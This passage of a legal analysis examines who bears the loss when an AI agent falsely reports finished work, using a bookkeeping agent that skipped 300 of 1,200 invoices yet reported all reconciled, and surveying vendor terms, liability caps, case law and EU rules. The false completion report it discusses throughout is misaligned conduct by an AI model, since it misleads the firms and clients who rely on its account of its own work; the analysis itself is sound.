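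Sierra promises slightly more. Its *Platform Services Agreement* (updated August 20, 2026) warrants that the platform will operate substantially as its documentation describes. OpenAI gave business customers a similar warranty in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement. Such a warranty would help the accounting firm if the documentation said that the agent opens every invoice in a folder, because skipping 300 would then be a breach. It would help much less if the documentation only described the agent's features.

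A salesperson's assurance would probably not protect the customer. Sierra's customers agree that they have not relied on any statement outside the contract, although Sierra does not exclude liability for fraud.

### Excluded losses and the liability cap

A buyer who proves a breach still has to show that the contract allows recovery of the loss. All four companies exclude consequential loss. The $40,000 of duplicate payments arose because people relied on the books, so a vendor would argue that the exclusion covers them. The firm could reply that missed duplicates are the direct result of a failed reconciliation. The outcome would depend on how the governing law defines consequential loss.

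The exclusions can also cover the 3,000 dollars for redoing the work. Anthropic and Sierra exclude the cost of substitute services, such as hiring another bookkeeper. The firm would have a better argument if its own staff redid the reconciliation, except against Cognition, which excludes "increased costs" as well as replacement services. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's Services Agreement does not mention substitute services, so the firm would have a stronger claim under it.

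OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the agreement's exclusion of consequential loss, which matches the earlier version's, and reports that liability is still capped at twelve months' fees. The table compares the liability caps for a customer that has paid 200 dollars a month for at least a year.

| Terms | Version | Cap on total liability | Cap in the example |
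|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Effective January 1, 2026 | 12 months' fees | 2,400 dollars |
| Anthropic, business | Text of November 23, 2026 | 12 months' fees | 2,400 dollars |
| Anthropic, consumer | Effective October 8, 2025 | 6 months' fees or 100 dollars, whichever is greater | 1,200 dollars |
| Sierra | Updated August 20, 2026 | 12 months' fees | 2,400 dollars |
| Cognition, self-serve | Updated April 3, 2025 | 6 months' fees | 1,200 dollars |

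ConductAtlas gives June 17, 2025 as the effective date of Anthropic's business terms. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Pro even when the user is an organisation, and this halves the cap in the example.

Caps are lower still for trial products. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, as of November 2026, limit its liability for beta services to 1,000 dollars or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. New customers also get less protection, because Sierra, Cognition and OpenAI base their caps on the fees a customer paid before the event that caused the loss. If the bookkeeping agent made its false report in the firm's first month, when the firm had paid 200 dollars, the cap would be 200 dollars.

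OpenAI's liability cap has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the clause from the current agreement. A buyer might argue that a developer was grossly negligent if its own tests showed that the agent often falsely reported work as complete and it sold the agent anyway. The developer could answer that it had published those results and told customers to check the work. Anthropic's business cap has an exception only for indemnities.

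### Indemnities running from customer to vendor

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs when an outsider makes a claim against that party. Suppose the client in the example sues the model's developer for 40,000 dollars instead of suing the firm or the vendor. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, business customers indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to applications they build on its models, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. The vendor of the bookkeeping agent could therefore have to pay the client's damages and OpenAI's legal fees in full, even if the model caused the failure.

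Anthropic's business customers indemnify it mainly against claims related to their inputs or to prohibited uses. Invoices are inputs, so the parties might well dispute whether the indemnity covers this claim. Anthropic's consumers give a much broader indemnity, which covers claims related to any use of the service or its actions. Cognition's customers indemnify it against claims based on their own negligence. A customer that passed on Devin's work without checking it could have to pay under that clause.

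### How common these terms are, and who gets better ones

Survey data suggest that AI contracts differ from other software contracts more in their warranties than in their liability caps. Mack's article for Stanford's CodeX centre, *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, uses data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Among AI vendors, 88% capped their own liability, compared with 81% of subscription software vendors. Only 17% of the AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of the software contracts. By that measure, Sierra's promise, though modest, is better than what most AI vendors offer.

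Mack does not give the number or dates of the AI contracts, so the seven-point difference in caps may mean little. The difference in warranties is harder to attribute to a small sample. Liability limits are not unique to AI. ConductAtlas found them at 252 of the 343 platforms it tracks, which include retailers and health services.

Large buyers can sometimes negotiate. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI*, a law-firm briefing of February 9, 2026, advises customers with valuable or custom-built deployments to ask for higher liability caps, wider indemnities, cover for the losses that standard terms exclude, and the right to audit the agent. It warns that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may be unable to negotiate. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (April 2026) reports that sophisticated buyers are pressing for promised accuracy levels and for liability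 tied to outcomes. Vendors resist some of these demands, but the law firm sees them slowly making concessions where the agent does critical work.

Both firms describe their own practice and give no figures for how often buyers succeed. They also advise companies on these negotiations, so they have a commercial interest in presenting standard terms as a problem. Still, neither suggests that a customer paying 200 dollars a month will get anything but the standard terms.

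### The invoice example under a twelve-month cap

Assume the accounting firm promised its client a complete reconciliation and did not limit its own liability. The client claims 40,000 dollars from the firm, and the firm pays another 3,000 to redo the work, so it starts with a loss of 43,000 dollars. The firm is unlikely to escape the client's claim by blaming the software. Thomson Reuters' terms for an automatic translation feature in its tax and accounting software state that using the feature does not relieve customers of responsibility to third parties for their financial statements.

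The firm then turns to the vendor. It has to prove a breach, which may be impossible if the vendor promised nothing about the work, and overcome the exclusion of consequential loss. If it does both and has been a customer for a year, it can recover at most $2,400, or 5.6% of its loss, and must bear the other $40,600 itself.

The vendor will probably recover nothing on its own claim against the developer, because the developer never promised that the model's reports would be accurate and, under terms like Anthropic's, required the vendor to warn customers about them. The developer's liability cap is less of an obstacle, since it is based on everything the vendor paid for the model that year, for all its customers. If a vendor has 1,000 customers like this firm and spends a quarter of its revenue on the model, the cap would be 600,000 dollars, well above a claim of 2,400 dollars.

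| Outcome | Firm bears | Vendor bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's claim fails | 43,000 dollars | 0 | 0 |
| The firm recovers the cap, the vendor recovers nothing | 40,600 dollars | 2,400 dollars | 0 |
| The firm recovers the cap, the vendor recovers it all from the developer | 40,600 dollars | 0 | 2,400 dollars |

In these outcomes, the client avoids the loss only because the firm pays. If the firm is insolvent or has capped its own liability, the client, who never saw any of the AI terms, bears some or all of the $40,000.

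The vendor's cap also protects the developer, because the vendor cannot pass on a loss that it did not have to pay. Removing the developer's cap would change nothing in this example. Buying directly from a developer on the same terms would not help the firm much either. The firm would need to win only one claim, but that claim would still be worth at most 2,400 dollars.

### The vendors' case for these terms

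The vendors' best argument for the liability limits is price. Anthropic tells consumers that it would not offer its services on these terms without the limits. A vendor might take that position because, in the example, full liability at the higher of Transluce's two rates would cost it the 774 dollars a month calculated earlier, compared with at most 43 dollars under the cap.

The other 731 dollars become the firm's expected loss. A firm that pays 200 dollars and bears that risk is no better off on average than one that pays 931 dollars for full cover, unless it can prevent or absorb losses more cheaply than the vendor, as it sometimes can. A firm with small clients has less at stake than one with large clients, and if both paid the same price for full cover, the first would be subsidising the second. This is a good reason for some cap, but it does not justify setting the cap at a year's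 fees, which have little to do with either firm's possible losses.

Vendors also argue that they do not control how customers use the agent. The customer chooses the documents, instructions and permissions, and Sierra says in its agreement that an agent's accuracy depends on what the customer gives it. This argument is persuasive about the size of a loss, since the vendor cannot know whether a client will pay bills from the books or just file the books away, but it is less persuasive about the accuracy of the completion report. The firm supplied all 1,200 invoices, and nothing it did made the agent skip 300 of them. Clifford Chance similarly observes that, within the permissions a customer sets, the supplier largely controls whether the agent acts properly, yet the customer absorbs the consequences if the agent breaks the law.

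A third argument is that nobody can predict what a language model will produce. Sierra cites the "non-deterministic nature" of the models when it asks customers to accept that output may be wrong or incomplete. But a vendor can know roughly how often jobs go wrong without predicting any single one, because it sees thousands of them while the firm sees one a month. A program that counts opened invoices also works no matter how unpredictable the model is.

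Vendors already accept one kind of loss they cannot predict. Anthropic indemnifies business customers, without a cap, against claims that the model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. OpenAI offers similar cover, also uncapped in its May 2025 agreement, though both vendors attach exceptions. One justification for this cover is that the developer chose the training data and is best placed to manage the risk. The developer also chose how to train the model to report on its work, so the same reasoning supports making it bear at least part of the loss when those reports are false.

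All three arguments are weaker when the vendor sells an agent to work without supervision. Reworked, a trade publication, argues that the standard disclaimers made commercial sense when a person reviewed every output before acting on it. Buyers of agents are often paying to avoid that review. Cognition invites visitors to its *Service Level Agreement* web page to "hire" Devin, "the AI software engineer", but its self-serve terms contain no promise of a result. A buyer who took the slogan literally would expect more than software sold "as is", though the slogan is not quite a promise of unsupervised work, since companies review human engineers' code too.

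Vendors' terms are harder to justify in customer service. Sierra makes customers responsible for evaluating output, as appropriate to the use, before relying or acting on it. But its agents talk directly to the public. If one falsely confirmed a refund, as in Advani's airline example, the passenger would hear it before anyone at the airline could check, although the airline could test the agent before launch and review conversations afterwards. Placing the loss on the airline might still be a fair exchange for a lower price, but it can't be justified on the ground that the airline should have checked first.

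## What the law adds to or takes from the contract

Under the standard terms, the accounting firm in the invoice example bears at least $40,600 of its $43,000 loss. The law can change that by giving people claims that no contract mentions, including against companies they never dealt with, and by allowing courts to disregard some exclusions and caps. Courts have said very little so far about an AI agent's report on its own work, so lawyers have to argue from older cases and a handful of decisions about chatbots.

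The main difficulty is that the loss is purely financial, with no injury or property damage. Unless a contract provides for it, courts are reluctant to compensate such a loss when the claimant complains only of careless work. They are more willing when the claimant relied on a false statement. If an agent skipped 300 of 1,200 invoices but reported that it had reconciled them all, the claimant is therefore often better off suing over the false report than over the skipped invoices.

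### Whose statement the report is

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

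To win a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal found all five. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, and the tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the tickets would have cost with the discount.

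The decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether those terms protected the airline. An AI vendor would certainly submit its disclaimers as evidence.

In the invoice example, the accounting firm is in Air Canada's position towards its client, or a slightly worse one, because its own staff passed on the books. Its claim against the vendor is harder, because it has to show that the agent's report was the vendor's statement. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges and lawyers, considers this kind of problem. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *AI liability*, a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements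 as those of a business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, but would be unlikely to treat a model's developer as making statements to users. A provider that labels output as AI-generated and says it hasn't reviewed it is also less likely to be responsible, though it may still imply something about how well it tested the tool.

Vendors' terms contain such disclaimers. But a vendor that sells a bookkeeping agent designs it to tell customers when their books are done, and customers have no other account of the work. They can therefore reasonably argue that the agent's report is presented as the vendor's own statement.

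German courts have gone at least as far as the Canadian tribunal. In Hamm, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a cosmetic medical practice whose chatbot had told visitors that its two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither was, and the practice's web pages had never claimed it. According to the judgment, which the association has published, the practice argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside company had built it and trained it only on correct texts. The court still treated the chatbot's answers as the practice's own conduct. The practice had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which showed that it had enough control over the chatbot. On that reasoning, the accounting firm could not defend itself against its client by pointing out that the vendor built the agent.

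A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), applied similar reasoning to Google on 28 May. Google's AI summaries had connected a publishing house with subscription scams. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, because they organised and evaluated the search results in new words and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that readers' ability to disprove a statement does not normally relieve its maker of liability, and that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every source behind it.

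That last point also applies to completion reports, and it is a good argument against vendors' duty-to-check clauses. The Munich case differs from the invoice example, though, because the publisher was the subject of the false statement, had not relied on it, and had no contract with Google. The publisher also sought an injunction, which doesn't require fault under German law, whereas a claim for damages generally does.

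Four days later, a Berlin court decided differently. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court held that Google was not itself using a perfume maker's trademarks when its AI answers mentioned cheaper imitations, partly because the answers closely followed the linked search results. The firm reconciles the two cases by asking whether the output looks like a search result or an independent statement. A completion report is clearly an independent statement by that test, because it doesn't summarise anyone else's web page.

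Both rulings against a deployer or provider could still be overturned. The law firm CMS reports in *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) that the Hamm judgment was not final in June and could be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Security Management reports that Google has announced an appeal in the Munich case. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, nevertheless sees German courts converging, and cites earlier decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg under different statutes.

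Schneier (2026) defends this approach in *AI and Liability* by arguing that if companies could blame the AI, they would have a reason to replace human staff with software and escape responsibility for every mistake. This is a strong argument for holding the deployer responsible, but it doesn't determine whether the deployer should be able to recover its loss from the vendor or developer.

US agency law, which governs acting on someone else's behalf, may make vendors directly liable. Frankfurt Kurnit points to *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against the vendor of a screening tool, on the theory that the vendor was the employers' agent. The client in the invoice example would struggle to rely on that case, because US discrimination statutes expressly cover employers' agents and no similar statute covers bookkeeping.

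It also matters when the false statement is made. Moffatt relied on one when buying, but a completion report comes after the sale. England's Misrepresentation Act 1967 helps only people who entered a contract because of a false statement, so the firm could not use it to undo the original subscription, though it might be able to undo a later renewal. The general claim for negligent misstatement doesn't have this limit, and can cover the firm's decision to pass on the books and the client's decision to make payments based on them.

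### Fraud, and whose knowledge counts

A claimant who proves fraud is better off than one who proves only negligence, because they can usually recover all the financial loss the fraud caused, and courts are unwilling to let a company limit its liability for its own fraud. In 2025, California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury. The ruling does not prevent a contract from capping damages for ordinary breaches.

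The facts of *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a California case, resemble false completion. A manufacturer supplied clutches with certificates stating that they met the agreed specification, although it had changed how it made them. The California Supreme Court allowed the helicopter maker to sue for fraud over its financial loss. It treated the false certificates as separate from the faulty clutches, much as a buyer might separate a false completion report from the unfinished work. But the court limited its ruling to deliberate misstatements that also exposed the buyer to liability to others.

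The claimant has to prove that someone knew the statement was false or made it without caring whether it was true. When an agent writes the report, the vendor's staff may never have seen it. Courts have faced a similar problem in automated trading.

In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange caused B2C2's trading program to sell ether for about 250 times its market price. No human at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened. Quoine reversed them, and when B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known that the buyers were mistaken. The majority examined what the programmer knew rather than attribute knowledge to the program. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, Quoine had to show that the programmer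 knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept such an offer, and acted to exploit the mistake. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the trade. The programmer had set the extreme price as a safeguard in case market data ran out, and Quoine lost.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's test, which looks to the programmer's knowledge, is difficult to apply to language models. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) describes the programs in that case as deterministic, meaning that they always respond to the same input in the same way. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* likewise links the programmer's knowledge to such programs staying within parameters the programmer sets. A language model's developer writes no rule that makes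 an agent report 1,200 invoices after opening 900, and may know only that the model makes false reports in some share of its tests. The Singapore case also concerned mistake in contract, so a court deciding a fraud claim need not follow it.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Courts that took this approach to agents would ask what an honest person at the vendor would have thought on reading the transcript. That person would have seen at once that the report was false. The vendor would then be responsible for knowledge none of its staff had, which may be why courts would hesitate to find fraud.

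English law probably takes a middle course. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that fraud requires human knowledge, belief or recklessness, but that people need not have reviewed each output if they were sufficiently involved in setting the AI's parameters or objectives or in deploying it. Slaughter and May adds that they must have intended others to act on the statement, or have been reckless about its truth. A vendor could meet that test if it knew its agent falsely reported opening files but left the message in place to keep customers paying. A developer that published its false-completion rate and told customers to check the work probably would not.

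A buyer has a simpler case if a human lied about the agent. If a salesperson promises that the agent opens every invoice, knowing that it does not, the false statement is the salesperson's and a court does not need to attribute it to software. The buyer then needs evidence of what the salesperson knew, which internal test results could provide. A vendor that never tests its agent is less exposed to a fraud claim than one that tests it and stays silent about the results, but the lack of testing would count against the vendor in a negligence claim.

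### Implied duties for goods and services

The law adds different promises to contracts for goods and contracts for services. In the United States, Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every state except Louisiana has adopted, adds a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose if the seller regularly sells goods of that kind. If the seller knows of a buyer's particular purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's judgment, the goods must suit that purpose too. The seller is liable if the goods fall short, even if it was careful. A service provider usually has to use only reasonable care and skill. England draws a similar distinction in the Sale of Goods Act 1979 and the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982.

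If the bookkeeping agent counted as goods, the firm could argue that a reconciliation tool that skips a quarter of the invoices is unfit for its purpose. If it counts as a service, the firm has to show what a careful vendor would have done differently. An obvious example is adding a program that counts the invoices the agent opened. Under US law, however, a vendor can generally disclaim both duties to a business customer, and the standard terms do so.

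The client has a better claim against the firm, because accountants owe their clients reasonable care and skill and the firm is less likely to have disclaimed that duty. According to A&O Shearman, the UK taskforce considers a professional's failure to oversee an AI system's outputs likely to be negligent, and a failure to carry out due diligence on the system likely to be a breach of duty. Failing to tell a client where AI was used may also be a breach. A firm that accepted the agent's report without looking at any invoices would find it hard to defend itself.

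### Revocation of acceptance

A buyer who has accepted goods can no longer reject them, but section 2-608 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets the buyer revoke that acceptance if a defect substantially impairs the goods' value to the buyer. The buyer must have accepted without discovering the defect, either because it was hard to find or because of the seller's assurances. The buyer also has to notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have, and before the goods have substantially changed for reasons other than the defect. A buyer who revokes has the same rights as if it had rejected the goods from the start.

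This nearly describes false completion. The firm accepted the books because the report assured it that the agent had reconciled every invoice, and the firm could not easily have discovered the gap from the report. The official comment to the section says assurances matter because they lead buyers to delay looking for defects. It treats good-faith and bad-faith assurances alike for this purpose, so the buyer does not have to prove what anyone at the vendor knew.

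Article 2 may not help the firm because it applies to goods, defined mainly as things that are movable when the parties identify them to the contract. US courts have often treated packaged software as goods. A federal appeals court did so in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), partly because a program becomes movable once it is on a disk. Courts are less likely to treat access to software on a vendor's servers as goods, because the customer receives nothing to keep. Where a deal mixes goods and services, courts commonly ask which predominates. A monthly subscription to a bookkeeping agent looks like a service under either approach. A one-off purchase of a finished program written by an agent is more likely to count as a sale of goods, but that is still uncertain.

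A court could apply section 2-608 to services by analogy, but the firm would gain little. Revocation entitles the buyer to its money back, here 200 dollars, and lets it seek damages for replacement and consequential loss. The contract's exclusions and cap still limit those damages unless the court finds those terms unconscionable. The firm might also lose the right to revoke by waiting too long. If the firm had access to the transcript from the beginning, the vendor could argue that the firm should have discovered the gap on the first day rather than the sixtieth.

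### Negligence and purely financial loss

Negligence matters most to people who have no contract with the company they blame. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss. AI changes these elements less than it might seem. *You're Only Liable Twice*, from Technology's Legal Edge, warns that a claimant may struggle to show which of an agent's autonomous decisions caused the harm, but the loss from the unopened invoices is easier to trace than most.

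The more serious obstacle is the economic loss rule. US courts generally do not award negligence damages for financial loss unless it follows from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Their first main reason is that companies that deal with each other can allocate such losses by contract, and should not be able to escape a bad bargain by suing in negligence. The second is that financial loss can spread without limit, as when a bank relies on inaccurate books to make a loan and its own investors then lose money. German law reaches a similar result because its general negligence provision, section 823(1) of the Civil Code, covers harm to life, health, property and similar rights, but not purely financial loss.

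Negligent misstatement is the main exception. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, a business that carelessly supplies false information for others to use in their transactions can be liable for their financial loss. It is liable only to those it meant to inform, or knew that the recipient would inform, and only for the kind of transaction the information was meant for. A vendor that sells to accounting firms knows that they pass the books on to clients, so the client in the example might qualify. A bank that later sees the same books is less likely to qualify, unless the vendor knew about the loan.

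When someone loses money by relying on a careless statement, English courts ask whether the defendant assumed responsibility for it. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), an advertising agency relied on a bank's favourable reference for a customer and lost about £17,000. The House of Lords established that a careless statement could lead to liability for financial loss, but the bank won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". A vendor that tells customers to check everything would also argue that it had not assumed responsibility, but this argument is weaker against the client, who never saw the vendor's terms.

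According to A&O Shearman, the UK taskforce thinks that whether a company owes a duty depends on its place in the supply chain. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The developer of a specialised application may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, hard for users to detect and harmful. False completion fits that description well, because developers measure it, the agent's report hides it, and users act on that report. But the taskforce's example is a tool for reading medical scans, where the harm is physical, and a court would be slower to recognise the same duty for lost money.

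Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* stresses another part of the statement, that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. This is compatible with the taskforce's doubts about model developers. An agent's autonomy does not usually break the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm, but the claimant must still establish that the developer owed a duty.

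California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it too creates no new duty and leaves the economic loss rule in place. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was at fault, so the vendor could argue that the firm should have checked the work. In England, too, a court can reduce damages for the claimant's own fault. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce added this defence to its final statement, which does not bind courts but is likely to influence them.

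### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's new rules on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. As Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains, a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the producer was careless. The new directive expressly treats software and AI systems as products, including software that customers use over the internet. It also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, which could include the developer of a model inside someone else's agent. Contracts cannot exclude this liability.

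In theory, the directive solves most of the problems that other routes leave open. But only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes pure financial loss, as well as property and data used exclusively for professional purposes, so the accounting firm and its corporate client would recover nothing.

The directive would cover some false completions. Suppose a consumer's agent fails to back up the family's photographs, reports that it has, and then erases the old disk. The family could claim for the lost private data against the vendor, and possibly the developer, without proving fault. If the agent instead falsely reported that it had paid a tax bill, the directive would not cover the penalty.

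English law is narrower still, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies mainly to physical products. It may cover AI in a smart fridge but probably not a stand-alone agent. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the law treats pure software.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output, unless the company proved otherwise. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. It would have done little for the accounting firm, because it let each country decide which losses a claimant can recover. German law, for example, would still have excluded most purely financial losses.

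### Unfair terms

Several legal systems let courts strike out exclusions and caps, with the most protection for consumers. Under EU Directive 93/13, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies a similar test and also bars traders from excluding their duty to provide services with reasonable care.

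Under another provision of the same act, anything a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account in a later decision about that service. If an agent's message counts as the trader's, as the reasoning in *Moffatt* suggests, then "I have filed your tax return" could become a contractual promise once the consumer relies on it. No court appears to have decided this, and vendors would no doubt argue that the message describes a task and not the service.

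The accounting firm is not a consumer, but in England it may still have some protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that relies on its written standard terms to limit its liability for breach must show that the limit is reasonable. In *St Albans v. ICL* (1996), a council lost about £1.3 million after it set a local tax rate using a supplier's software, which had overstated the number of people who would pay. The Court of Appeal agreed that the supplier's £100,000 cap on liability was unreasonable. The supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance, and the council had little power to negotiate.

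That cap was about 7.6% of the loss, compared with 5.6% in the invoice example. The accounting firm also had no power to negotiate, but the vendor could reply that it charged only $200 a month and that the firm could have insured itself. English courts have since been less sympathetic to business customers. In *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap at the contract price, roughly £105,000, against a claim for £5.5 million, and emphasised that experienced businesses are usually the best judges of their own bargains. That reasoning is less convincing when a small firm accepted the terms by clicking a button.

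German courts are stricter than US courts with standard terms between businesses. A vendor generally cannot use such terms to exclude liability for gross negligence, or to limit its liability for breaching a core duty to less than the typical, foreseeable loss. US courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but they seldom do so for a business that could have read the contract.

The choice of governing law can matter more than the wording of the liability cap. If a US vendor's contract with an English firm selects Californian law, the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 will usually not apply unless the vendor chose that law mainly to avoid it. A choice-of-law clause is less likely to deprive consumers of their local protection.

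### Who each route reaches in the invoice example

The table assumes that the firm and its client are both businesses.

| Route | Main obstacle | Purely financial loss? | Party it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | Showing that the report was the defendant's statement | Yes | The firm, possibly the vendor |
| Fraud | Proving a human's knowledge or recklessness | Yes, usually without a cap | The vendor or developer, but only with evidence that its staff knew |
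| Implied duty of care | Disclaimers and the liability cap | Yes | The firm, less often the vendor |
| Revocation of acceptance | Agent work is probably not goods | The fee, and more only if the contract allows | The vendor |
| Negligence without a false statement | The economic loss rule | Rarely | Nobody beyond the firm |
| EU product liability | Covers only natural persons and certain kinds of damage | No | Nobody |
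| Unfair-terms control | Weak protection for businesses, especially in the US | Removes a cap but creates no claim | The vendor |

The firm is the easiest party to sue. Its client can claim for breach of contract or professional negligence, and neither the agent's autonomy nor the vendor's role is a good defence. The contract usually still limits the firm's own claim against the vendor, so the firm bears most of the loss unless it can prove fraud or persuade a court to strike out the liability cap.

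The client might recover more from the vendor than the firm can. The 2,400-dollar cap on the firm's claim does not bind the client, who could in principle claim the full 40,000 dollars for negligent misstatement. This would matter most if the firm were insolvent. The client would have to show that the vendor owed it a duty, and the vendor could cite its disclaimers as evidence that it never assumed responsibility to anyone. If the vendor's contract with the firm included a broad indemnity, the vendor could try to recover from the firm what it paid the client.

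The developer is the hardest company in the chain to hold liable. It made no promise to the firm or the client, a court is unlikely to treat the agent's report as the developer's own statement, and its published warnings make fraud difficult to prove. Striking out the vendor's liability cap would only move the loss from the firm to the vendor, whose own claim against the developer would probably still fail. A&O Shearman describes companies in the vendor's position as the "squeezed middle", liable to their customers but unable to pass the loss up the chain.

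## What outsourcing contracts and freelance platforms do

Businesses paid for work they could not fully check long before AI agents existed. A company that outsources its bookkeeping or hires a freelancer online receives a message that the job is done and has to decide whether to pay. Outsourcing contracts often give the buyer more protection than AI vendors' standard terms. Freelance platforms give the buyer less protection than outsourcing contracts, but their rules are quick and cheap to use, and AI agents already work under them.

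### The usual steps in an outsourcing contract

Suppose the accounting firm in the invoice example had hired an outside bookkeeping company under a negotiated contract. The contract would probably start with an acceptance test, in which the buyer checks the finished work against agreed criteria before approving it. A good test for this job would require a matching order and payment for every invoice, plus a list of the invoices the contractor could not match. Work that skipped 300 invoices would fail that test on the day of delivery. A test that only checked whether the books balance might miss them.

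Buyers can be slow to test work, so contractors ask for deemed acceptance, which means the contract treats the work as accepted if the buyer starts using it or doesn't reject it within an agreed period. This is a reasonable request, because a buyer could otherwise use the work for months and still refuse to pay. But the rule also helps a contractor whose report is false, since a buyer who believes the report has little reason to test the work. The accounting firm would probably have accepted the books on both grounds, because it stayed silent and passed them to its client.

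Acceptance usually ends the buyer's right to reject the work, but the contractor often remains responsible for faults during a warranty period, which is mainly useful for latent defects. The client found the duplicate payments on day 60, so the firm would have a warranty claim only if the period lasted at least that long. A short warranty is less of a problem for software that crashes, because it tends to crash soon after people start using it, whereas an unopened invoice causes no visible problem until someone notices it was paid twice.

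The warranty usually requires the contractor to redo the work at its own expense, which would save the firm most of the $3,000 it would otherwise spend. This penalizes a human contractor, which has to pay its staff a second time. But an AI vendor can rerun the job for very little, and the same agent might again skip invoices and report success. A buyer of agent work would therefore do better with a right to have someone else redo it at the vendor's expense.

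Contracts for continuing services often add service credits, which reduce the next bill when the contractor misses a target, such as processing a certain share of invoices on time. The buyer doesn't have to prove a loss to get one. But a credit is usually a fraction of the fee, and even a credit for the full $200 monthly fee would cover only 0.5% of the $40,000 in duplicate payments. Credits also depend on who measures the service. If the contractor counts a job as done whenever its agent reports finishing it, false reports will improve the contractor's score.

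A liability cap limits any remaining claims. Outsourcing buyers can sometimes negotiate exceptions to the cap, or a higher cap than an AI vendor's standard terms provide, but they commonly give up claims for consequential loss as well. The firm would therefore have a much better chance of recovering the $3,000 than the $40,000.

### When acceptance is final under US federal contracts

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the public rulebook for US government purchasing, covers faults that surface after acceptance. Its clause *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), still in force in 2026, makes acceptance "conclusive, except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud", or where the contract provides otherwise. A false completion report could fit any of the three named exceptions.

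The 300 unopened invoices were probably a latent defect if the vendor delivered only the books and the report. If it also delivered the transcript, a tribunal might well expect a business buyer to run a program that counts the opened files.

Proving fraud would require showing what people at the vendor knew, which is as difficult here as in the fraud claims discussed earlier. A gross mistake amounting to fraud is easier to prove because tribunals that hear federal contract disputes have generally looked for a major error, a misstatement by the contractor and the government's reliance on that misstatement, without requiring an intent to deceive. The invoice example closely fits that description. If the agent had skipped three invoices instead of 300, the vendor could more easily argue that the mistake was not gross.

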